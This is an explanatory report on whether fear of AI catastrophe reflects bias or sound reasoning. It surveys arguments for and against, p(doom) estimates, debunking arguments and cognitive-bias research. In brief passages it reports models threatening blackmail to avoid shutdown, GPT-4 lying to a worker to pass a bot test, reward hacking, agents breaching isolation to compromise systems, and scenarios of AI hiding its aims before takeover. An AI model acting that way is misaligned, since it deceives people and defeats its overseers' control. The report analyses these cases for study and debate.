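# Is concern about AI catastrophe better explained by bias or by sound reasoning about tail risks?

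## What do the two sides claim about AI catastrophe?

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by artificial intelligence that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. Computer scientists and philosophers have long disagreed about how likely one is. In May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10%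 within ten years. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the research behind today's AI, was not worried "at all", Forlini reported a few weeks later in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

In this report, the concerned are people who think AI catastrophe is likely enough to need urgent action. The sceptics think it is very unlikely, or that the case for it is too weak to act on. People in either camp may have different events in mind when they talk about catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. By their definition, a permanent loss of control is existential even if everyone survives.

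### The case for concern

The case for concern has four steps, beginning with capability. In *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that human ability is not the upper limit for machines. Programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. The institute's researchers expect something similar for general ability, resulting in superintelligence, which they define as AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including science and war. This could happen sooner if AI systems help design their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

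Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so skill at Go is limited evidence of an ability to run a laboratory or an army. But this part of the case has become harder to dismiss. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay on the website of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the change as going from chatbots in 2024 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 2026.

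The second step concerns goals. A machine has a goal, in this sense, if its behaviour steers toward a result even when circumstances change. Developers do not write such goals into a modern system's code. They reward the system during training for results they can measure, which may differ from the results they want. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a mostly sceptical commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the example of a program trained on a racing game. Its developers rewarded it for points, assuming that this would lead it to win, but it learned to go in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Alignment is the problem of closing this gap between intended and actual behaviour. The example shows that the gap occurs in small systems, but no game can show whether a far more capable system would pursue a wrong goal consistently, over years and against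 opposition.

The next step in the argument concerns power. A capable planner has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown whatever its final goal is, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no system can reach its goal after someone has switched it off. This requires no malice or fear of death. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent system tasked with making paper clips, which takes over resources from every other activity and then treats the people who try to stop it as obstacles. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, calls survival the most dangerous of these intermediate goals. Some laboratory evidence supports the pattern. Brookings cites Anthropic's own account of two 2025 models that, in tests, sometimes threatened to expose a researcher's affair if he shut them down.

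The last step in the argument is that the catastrophe would be permanent. A system weaker than its overseers may behave well because misbehaviour would fail, then misbehave once it would succeed. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but Grey and Segerie point out that an existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop gradually and to be made safe. In September 2026 he wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported.

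*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, combines all four steps in one story. Steven Pinker, a psychologist and one of the best-known sceptics, quotes its darker ending in disbelief in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In that ending, a superintelligent system behaves well until its makers think they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. It then covers the plains and icecaps with factories and, in mid-2030, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Its authors called 2027 the single most likely year for the turning point, though their median dates were somewhat later.

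People could also cause a catastrophe by deliberately using AI to design a pathogen or attack power grids. Most of this argument doesn't apply to that risk, because a perfectly obedient system would be as useful to them as any other. Many sceptics who dismiss the risk of AI going rogue accept some version of this danger.

### The sceptical replies

A sceptic needs to refute only one step of the four-step argument, and a common choice is the step about goals. Brookings argues that AI models are tools that do nothing unless people tell them to, and that any purposes they seem to have of their own are an illusion. This is a strong reply to the idea of a machine that becomes conscious and resents its makers. It is weaker against the argument about power, which starts from a task that a human has assigned. Brookings concedes this a few paragraphs later, when it warns that a badly specified task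 could go seriously wrong in a superintelligent system. It also describes how researchers asked GPT-4 to hire a person to get it past a test meant to keep out bots. The model told the worker that it had a vision impairment, though nobody had asked it to lie.

The same disagreement shapes how people interpret the break-ins of summer 2026. In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini, blaming leaky containment. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Hall recounts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the company at first described them as failures of operations more than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth, it emphasized the models'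 biased reasoning and recklessness, although its own faulty test setups had made the incidents possible. Both descriptions can be true of one event, since the models pursued an assigned task past limits that their makers had meant to enforce.

Other sceptics dispute the takeover scenario rather than the claims about AI's goals. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written after the 2023 statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues observe that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or altering the environment. They find none of these in AI's current relationship with people. AI depends on humans for electricity, chips, cables and repairs, and a superintelligence would presumably recognise this and preserve them. Ending that dependence would require automated mines, factories and shipping, which would be slow to build and would give people a chance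 to intervene at every stage.

Richards and colleagues do not call extinction impossible, and they grant that a superintelligence might decide humans were superfluous once machines ran the whole supply chain. In *AI 2027*, the killing also comes after the factories are built. The two accounts disagree about how long building the factories would take, and whether people would notice the danger and stop while they still could.

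The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case that AI will develop and spread slowly in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming like a separate species. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control a system safely without aligning it.

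A third reply is that engineers will fix problems as they appear. LeCun calls the recent incidents "totally preventable". Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that they have generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. That is good advice about agents that break into computers, but it does not address the main fear of people concerned about catastrophe, which is that the first failure could be one nobody can recover from. The people responsible for fixing the problems do not express much confidence either. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

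Finally, sceptics say the evidence is missing. Richards and colleagues argue that uncertainty grows so fast as forecasts reach further ahead that planning around distant ones is impractical. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. People concerned about catastrophe can accept that finding, since their claim is about later systems, but they cannot dismiss the lack of evidence. Although nobody can observe an extinction in advance, anyone who predicts dangerous tendencies in capable machines should expect early signs of them in weaker ones.

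Later developments have also weakened some sceptical evidence. In July 2025 Brookings concluded that there was "plenty of time" because AI agents performed poorly and, it said, were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of a human technician. In September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described leaps within a single year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research. These advances remove one reason for thinking the danger remote, but they do not affect the arguments about goals and physical limits.

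### Probability, tail risk and p(doom)

Both sides state their views as probabilities. Here a probability is a degree of belief, a number for how strongly a person expects something. The chance of rolling a six can also be read as a frequency, measured over many rolls, but AI catastrophe has no such series of trials. Someone who gives it a 10% chance thinks it is about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from an urn of ten, and must also give a 90% chance that it will not happen.

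A single outcome does little to test such a probability estimate. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe over a given period at 10% gave a safe outcome a probability of 0.9, while someone who put it at 0.01% gave it 0.9999. The ratio is about 1.11, so a safe outcome would be only slight evidence for the lower estimate.

A tail risk is an unlikely but very harmful outcome at the far end of a range of possibilities. Most homeowners never have a house fire, for example, but they insure against one anyway. The term fits some positions on AI catastrophe better than others. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% is clearly describing a tail risk. Someone who puts it at 10% is describing an ordinary possibility, and someone who puts it above 50% expects it to happen.

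P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Estimates also cover different time periods, and some are conditional on somebody building superintelligence, while others include the chance that nobody does.

| Person | Estimate | Date | What it covers |
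|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | reported September 2026 | "doom", no time limit given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 50% | October 2026 | if superintelligence is built |
| Scott Alexander, psychiatrist and blogger, co-author of *AI 2027* | 20% to 33% | reported November 2026 | AI extinguishes humanity |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" |
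| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% to 20% | reported September 2026 | human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | September 2026 | all humans dead within ten years |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | 0% | June 2024 | "doom", no time limit given |

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that surveys of AI researchers also show widely varying estimates, and that over half of the 1,580 respondents in one 2024 survey put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

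Hinton said in 2024 that he thought the risk was above 50%, as Bensinger and colleagues record, but he also offered 10% within twenty years as a reasonable figure for governments. Part of the difference is that he lowers his own estimate to allow for colleagues who disagree with him. He told CNN that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Pinker calling them "moods with decimal points". Axios suggests that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of disaster.

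### Three questions in one dispute

The debate mixes up three questions: whether the risk is real, whether a particular person's belief about it is well founded, and what anyone should do about it.

Much of the public argument is about why people hold their views. Even if these explanations are accurate, they don't show how a superintelligent machine would behave. LeCun attributes the worry to "paranoia" among followers of effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good, and calls Amodei "deluded". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, traces the public's readiness to believe in extinction to the AI industry's framing and a long history of stories about intelligent machines. Others saw Hubinger's statement as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Those concerned about catastrophe also question why people disagree with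 them. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their essay is popular primarily because people would like it to be true, and its author admits to sharing the wish.

A belief held for a bad reason can still be true. Suppose two drivers reach an old bridge. One turns back because a fortune-teller warned him about water. The other drives on because a thorough inspection last month found no fault, and the bridge collapses under her because of a crack that no available instrument could have detected. She reasoned well but was wrong. The collapse does not make fortune-telling a sound method, but the first driver's superstition was no evidence that the bridge would hold. The origin of a belief can count against it in some conditions, which philosophers study under the name of debunking arguments.

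Views on what to do about AI don't follow directly from views on how dangerous it is. Robbins, in a satirical scorecard of the exchange between Pinker and Alexander, notes that both men think AI dangerous, favour regulating it and oppose banning it, although they disagree sharply about extinction. People who share the fear can also want opposite responses, as *Contra Scott on SURA* describes. Some hold that employees who believe their company is building something that could end the world should resign and warn the public. Alexander prefers to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies race ahead, then use their lead to work on safety before less careful rivals catch up. The essay takes the danger seriously but objects that this plan is functionally the same as that of people who only want to win.

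Bias and sound reasoning can both contribute to one person's belief about AI catastrophe. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, but would have said 12% on the same evidence if not all her friends had shared her fear. Her reasoning accounts for 12 of those percentage points and her surroundings for the other 8. Now suppose a sceptic says 0.01%, but would have said 2% if a higher risk had been less unwelcome to him. Bias has cut his estimate by a factor of 200, though he may still have sound reasons for thinking catastrophe unlikely. The useful question in both cases is how much of the belief each cause explains. Nobody can rerun a person's life with one motive removed, so any answer has to rest on indirect evidence, such as comparisons between people who know the same facts but stand to gain from different conclusions.

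## When does the origin of a belief count against it?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it. For example, some writers have suggested that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) replies in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that even if the diagnosis is right, anyone who wants to reject those ideas has to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave for them.

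The writer C. S. Lewis thought this mistake so common in the 1940s that he named it Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In the story, which appears in the John Locke Foundation's *That's not an argument* (2019), the young Bulver hears his mother dismiss his father's point by telling him that he says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining the error. Lewis had the Freudians and Marxists of his day in mind. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reproduces, he recommends first finding out whether the argument fails, as one checks a sum by working through it, and only then looking for the psychological causes of the mistake.

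Lewis did not deny that sound beliefs have causes too. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes him as calling a reason a special kind of cause. The philosopher Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. "You just believe that because..." is therefore a criticism only if the cause it names has no connection with the truth.

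### Debunking arguments

The full form of that criticism is a debunking argument, which has two premises in Kahane's version. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it does not track the truth. A coin flip is off track, and so is a mother's devotion if she would admire whatever her son did. If both premises hold, the person is not justified in holding the belief, at least once they learn how they formed it.

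Daniel Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, imagines someone who trusts a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that its author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any such place. The reader should stop believing the book, although its contents could still be true by chance, like the fortune-teller's warning about the bridge. If a telescope later showed mountains that the book describes, the reader would have a new reason to believe in them, and how the book was written would not affect that reason.

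The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some irrelevant facts in its history. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this is no objection to relativity. An off-track cause counts against a belief only if it explains so much that no truth-tracking process played a part. Showing that the belief began with such a cause is not enough either. Someone might start worrying about AI because of a film, study the subject for ten years and keep the worry because of what she found. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which the original bias also determines the reasons. Many people who fear AI catastrophe have spent years writing out their arguments, so a debunker has to show that they are rationalising.

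Even a successful debunking of a belief does not refute the independent arguments for it. If Marx accepted his reasons because of his skin disease, he was not entitled to his conclusion, but the reasons might still be good, and a healthy reader could accept them. Likewise, anyone can examine the four-step case for concern without knowing anything about the people who made it.

Kahane makes an exception for beliefs that rest on intuition alone. Once someone has explained the intuition away, such a belief has no other support, and there is little point in searching for a replacement. This matters for p(doom) figures, which Hinton described as gut feelings. If temperament alone decides whether a person says 5% or 50%, showing this removes the only support for choosing one number over the other.

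### What fear is worth as evidence

Debunking can also be partial, and probability theory shows by how much. Suppose the arguments alone support a prior, or starting estimate, of a 5% chance of AI catastrophe. Someone then learns that a group of well-informed people fear AI. How much their fear adds depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that they would feel it if the danger were real divided by the probability that they would feel it if the danger were not real. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

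If these people would fear AI with probability 0.8 whether or not the danger was real, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 5%, so their fear is no evidence either way. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, made the same point about attitudes that evolution has given to everyone. We would have such an attitude even if it were unjustified, so having it is no reason to think it justified.

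Now suppose the probability that people are afraid is 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it is not. The ratio is 2, so their fear doubles the odds of danger. A prior of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which become 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. Counting possible worlds gives the same result. If 50 of 1,000 worlds are dangerous, people are afraid in 30 of those and in 285 of the 950 safe ones, so 30 of the 315 worlds with frightened people are dangerous.

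The same figures determine what calm is worth:

| Chance of fear if the danger is real | Chance of fear if it is not | Estimate if people are afraid | Estimate if people are calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 9.5% | 2.9% |

In the second row, people would fear a harmless technology three times in ten, yet their fear is still evidence of danger. Showing that people often fear harmless things therefore doesn't cancel the evidence completely. To do that, a debunker has to show that they would be just as likely to fear the technology if it were harmless as if it were dangerous. But then he can't cite the calm of similar people as evidence of safety either.

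The debunking doesn't push the estimate below 5% in either case, because it only removes what the fear had added. Fear would count against the danger only if people were more afraid of AI when it was safe than when it was dangerous. But the estimate stays at or above 5% only if that 5% came from the arguments themselves. If someone settled on it partly because frightened friends assured her that the arguments were good, some of the fear is already in her prior, and debunking the fear should lower that too.

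### Is fear of AI projected terror?

Michael "Valentine" Smith's debunking of AI fear draws on his own experience. He co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, and mostly left that scene in 2018. In his profile on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI discuss it, he recalls realising that he had used fear of the world's end "like an addictive drug". He posted *Consider chilling out in 2028* on the forum in mid-2025.

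Smith's parents had lived through warnings of unbreathable air, the Y2K bug and the end of the Mayan calendar. His father thought that people who could not face their own deaths projected the fear onto the world. Smith suggests a source in infancy. A baby whom nobody holds may learn to build its distress into its picture of reality before it has words or a concept of other people. In his account, such a person can express the distress as an adult only by describing the world as horrifying. When many such people meet, they confirm one another's horror. This feels a little like comfort but leaves the original need unmet, so their predictions get worse.

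He was not sure that this was happening, and he thought the underlying problem was real. In the comments on the post, he guessed that people had exaggerated the danger but not invented it, and he put the chance that it was all projection close to zero. His argument therefore only partly debunks the concern. If he is right, terror has made some estimates too high.

One reader found Smith's talk of trauma "too much like Bulverism". Smith answered that he was not assuming anyone wrong and hoped to agree on signs that would show whether his own theory was mistaken. That clears him of the main fault of Bulverism, which is assuming that someone is wrong instead of showing it. But other readers pointed out that people with no connection to LessWrong make the same arguments about AI, and one remarked that the danger of building an uncontrolled superintelligence does not depend on whether Hinton or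 Bengio was held as a baby.

Smith had a good reply to these objections. If terror affects which arguments people look for and how convincing they find them, a frightened community will have compelling arguments whether or not the danger is real. Producing another compelling argument therefore doesn't settle whether the danger is real. He compared people worried about AI to someone having a panic attack in a burning building, who isn't helped by more proof of the fire.

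The comparison also shows the limit of his argument, because the building in it is on fire. A reader objected that Smith was contrasting the wrong possibilities. People need to know whether catastrophe is coming, and terror could be present in either case. Even proof of the terror would only make some of the arguments untrustworthy and leave everyone uncertain about catastrophe. Another reader added that a bias can be strong without being overwhelming, and that good arguments and experiments still have some force against it.

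Terror as the origin of a belief counts more against some steps in the argument than others. Frightened and calm people can check the same test results, but neither can look up how a far more capable system would behave. Predicting that takes judgment, which terror can affect more easily. If Smith is right about the terror, people concerned about AI catastrophe should trust their predictions about such systems less, but their reading of the experiments about as much as before.

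### Three tests for a fair debunking

A critic who debunks a belief fairly names a specific cause, shows that it influenced the people being described, and applies the same standard to both sides.

Smith does name a cause, though he says he is not attached to it. His readers proposed several others. One suggested that the end of the world is a good excuse for ignoring overdue bills and dirty dishes. Another thought that people wanted company and found it by worrying together. A third mentioned the appeal of belonging to an enlightened few. These theories predict different behavior, since someone who uses doom as an excuse should do less than other people, while someone driven by terror might work to exhaustion. The theory proposed by Smith's father has a further problem. An inability to face death could make a person see catastrophe everywhere or refuse to consider it at all, so it cannot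 explain why someone reacted one way and not the other.

Showing that the cause was at work is harder, and the projection theory has little evidence for this beyond Smith's own history and his impressions of people he knew. Two readers offered themselves as counterexamples. One had a lifelong anxiety disorder but was not very worried about AI. The other claimed to be grimmer and more traumatised than most people on the forum, but expected dangerous AI much later than they did. Smith answered the second that most traumatised people do not become alcoholics either, and that it takes a particular kind of trauma in particular circumstances. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because anyone offered as a counterexample may have had the wrong kind of trauma.

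The discussion did produce better ideas for tests. One reader proposed comparing how much attention people give a topic with how much it matters. The reader thought that predicted dates for advanced AI are exciting but matter less to strategy than their prominence suggests. Interpretability, the technical study of what happens inside a model, is important but stirs few emotions. People driven by terror would therefore concentrate on the dates, while people reasoning about strategy would give more time to interpretability. The reader had the impression that both groups exist and guessed that the emotional one was larger, but nobody had counted. Another proposal was to give worried people a standard mood questionnaire, then see whether those who took up exercise or meditation felt better and also became less convinced of the danger. Calmer people may differ in other ways, as Smith acknowledged,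 but such a study could at least show that he was wrong.

Smith himself proposed that if the world in January 2028 felt much as it had in mid-2025, people should stop and reconsider their focus on doom. A reader replied that most people with fairly short forecasts expected the decisive period to be about 2032 to 2037, so a quiet 2028 would hardly surprise them. It would also be very weak evidence about anyone's infancy. Smith conceded that he had misjudged what people were predicting, but he still wanted some sign that could show whether the situation was getting worse or just people's mood.

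The same standard applies to sceptics. Near the end of the discussion a reader accused Smith of "normalcy bias", a tendency to assume that life will go on as usual. A fuller version of the charge is that sceptics find the death of everyone they love unbearable to imagine, so they decide that it will not happen. This has the same form as the projection theory and needs the same evidence. The reader called the bias well documented in humans, but evidence about people in general does not show that the bias produced any particular sceptic's opinion. If sceptics would be calm whether or not AI was safe, their calm is no evidence of safety. Discounting it returns the estimate of risk to what the arguments support, but gives no reason to raise it further. It also does not change the strength of the argument that a machine would need people to run its mines and power stations.

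Kahane notes that debunking explanations may be available for both sides of a dispute. This is a problem for anyone who uses them to stay confident when others disagree. Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often people can rationally keep a belief by attributing bias to those who reject it. In the AI dispute, they can rarely do so on present evidence. LeCun attributes his opponents' view to paranoia and they attribute his to wishful thinking, but neither side has measured how much the alleged bias affects the other or looked for a similar bias in itself.

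Projection and denial can be held to the same standard and get different results. Suppose researchers gave anxious and calm people identical evidence about AI, and the anxious ones came away with much higher estimates of the danger. Suppose also that people who hated thinking about death gave the same estimates as everyone else. This would be some evidence for projection but none for denial. It still would not show whether the anxious people had overestimated the danger or the calm ones had underestimated it.

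## Which errors of judgment raise fear of AI, and which lower it?

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment that many people make regardless of the facts of the case. Researchers have named more than 200 biases, so a critic can find one to fit almost any opinion about AI. Only some of these biases have been shown in good experiments, and very few of those experiments were about AI.

Two of the lists that apply this research to catastrophic risks come from people who are themselves concerned about AI. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), written for a book published in 2008, reviews about a dozen biases. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the best-known people warning of extinction. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, drafted a shorter list in 2018. Many famous bias experiments had failed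 when other psychologists repeated them, so he chose effects that had held up. He was looking for reasons a development team might fail to notice that its system was dangerous, and nearly every bias he chose makes people feel too safe. He explained that overestimates of risk did not seem to be holding AI back.

In the most recent review, *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (*AI and Ethics*, 2025), Davies and Roy-Stang extend Yudkowsky's list and suggest how each bias might affect opinions about AI, but they mostly propose tests on AI rather than report them. All these writers picked biases that seemed relevant to them, so counting those that raise fear and those that lower it would not show which way people err.

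### Vivid stories and missing memories

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This misleads them when the examples they remember are not a fair sample, for instance because newspapers or films selected them. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which actually killed about 16 times as many, and they wrongly ranked homicide above diabetes as a cause of death. A follow-up study found that people's errors correlated with selective reporting of deaths in two newspapers at 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

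Films offer many memorable examples of dangerous AI. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024), a sceptical paper about advanced AI, cites a study of the 134 most highly rated science-fiction films on IMDb. Of the 108 robots in those films, 74 were human-shaped, and 68 of those could interact almost like people. In a common plot, humans look down on self-aware machines, which then threaten humanity. Yudkowsky complained that reporters cite the *Terminator* films in stories about AI. He thought they knew the films were fiction but recalled them as if they were a historical case that might happen again. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interviewee similarly said that the wonderful stories in Nick Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies in what they describe.

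The effect of films on people's beliefs is less clear. In three experiments, *It's the end of the world and they know it* (2018) found that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. It did not reduce their trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it, although critics of the genre had assumed it would. None of these results concerned the probability of an AI catastrophe.

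News affects fear of AI more directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about it, although participants still worried much more about immediate harms.

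Reacting to a headline can be reasonable, because a reader who learns that experts are worried has learned something relevant. To show availability bias, an experimenter would need a headline that was vivid but contained no new information.

The same uncertainty affects a survey from a March 2026 event at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 attendees' answers. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The newcomers may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, or a confident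 speaker may have impressed them too easily. The attendees had also chosen to come, and even before the event they were much more worried than the general public.

Availability also makes people underestimate some dangers, since nobody can remember a human extinction. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where residents treated the worst recent flood as the largest one they needed to worry about. Many refused insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but they also made people careless, and the remaining floods were so much more destructive that average yearly damage rose. Someone whose worst experience of AI is a chatbot's wrong answer could underestimate the danger in the same way. Repetition can also lower fear. Davies and Roy-Stang note that people tend to believe what they hear often, whether it is a prediction of doom or a company's claim that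 its products are safe.

A long run of success can also hide the risk of a rare disaster. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with a probability of 98% and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2%. On average, it loses $10.20 each time (0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000 = −$10.20). But an investor who makes it 24 times has a 62% chance of never losing, and would probably think it was a good investment.

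AI's record so far could be misleading in the same way, but an investment that earned $10 every time would have produced the same 24 gains. An unbroken run of gains is about 1.6 times as likely from the safe investment, so it is slight evidence for that one. People's neglect of unprecedented events is a reason to reject the argument that a catastrophe can't happen because it never has. It doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, because most of the unprecedented things people can imagine never happen.

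### Human motives in machines

Pinker thinks much of the fear of AI is explained by anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human feelings and motives to things that may not have them. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. The two go together in humans because natural selection is competitive. But intelligence is only the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, so a machine can be intelligent without having the goal of taking over the world. In his view, engineers who design an intelligent machine have no reason to give it that goal.

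Pinker's objection answers the film plot in which machines resent their masters, but not Bostrom's example of a paper-clip maker, which seeks power to make more paper clips and has no wish to rule. Pinker could still be right about why people find the argument about power convincing, if they are picturing an ambitious human rival. The argument makes sense even when restated without human terms, but whether real systems will behave this way is an engineering question.

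Anthropomorphism can also make people feel too safe. They may assume that a very capable machine would understand its makers' intentions and want to respect them, as a decent employee would. Chatbots that write politely make this assumption easy.

Some researchers suspect that language encourages the habit. The 2024 paper on films objects to the phrase "ever more powerful digital minds", which appeared in an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants give their views, read a briefing packet that presents an AI system in either human or non-human terms, and then give their views again. The experiment can test whether wording affects public opinion, but not whether the people who developed the argument about power did so by imagining a rival.

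A frightening name made little difference in at least one debate. The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied support for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants to ban weapons that choose their own targets. Support was no higher when her survey used that name than when it described a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that the weapons themselves, rather than the label, frightened people.

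### The appeal of apocalypse

Smith traced the fear of doom to distress in infancy. People may instead find the end of the world attractive. Scientific American's *Psychology Reveals the Comforts of the Apocalypse* reports the view that preparing for disaster helps people because it gives them goals. The psychologist Matthew Billet told DW that believers can tolerate threats that distress other people if they think they have a part to play and expect a utopia afterwards.

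Some fear of AI may come from an older expectation that the world will end soon. The best evidence comes from Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed 1,409 American adults. Nearly a third of those adults believed that the world would end within their lifetimes. The questionnaire also covered whether humans or a divine force would end it, how much control people felt they had over this, and whether it would be a good thing.

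The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to answer questions about one of five categories of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, explains that AI appeared just as an example of a technological risk. Only about 280 people would therefore have answered questions about technology.

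People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, rated their assigned risk as more severe. Those who thought the end was near also gave more support to extreme measures, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget on that risk. Billet told UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* that such people "care deeply" about the future, contrary to earlier research. People who expected a divine force to end the world gave less support to these measures. The patterns remained after the researchers allowed for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

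These results suggest that some of the public's fear of AI is not specifically about AI, since people who expect the world to end tend to rate other global risks as severe too. But the influence could also run the other way, because someone who has concluded that AI or nuclear war will probably kill everyone will say that the end is near. Nonreligious participants thought the end less imminent than religious ones did, so the findings provide little evidence about people who fear AI because of a technical argument rather than a prophecy. Billet does not assume that apocalyptic beliefs are mistaken, and says in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* that they have consequences whether or not they are accurate.

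Other experiments found people resisting the idea that humanity will end. In two of the five studies in *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016), participants read an article predicting the end of humanity. Those who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the prediction less than those who didn't. The researchers concluded that belief in a soul protects people from the threat of humanity's demise. If so, someone without that protection has a motive to reject the prediction. This gives some experimental support to the theory that sceptics are in denial, though the studies did not test AI.

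Survey answers about the end of the world may also overstate what people believe. In a May 2012 Ipsos poll, about one person in seven thought the end of the world was near, and 8% expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, notes that few of them seem to have taken out large loans that they expected never to repay.

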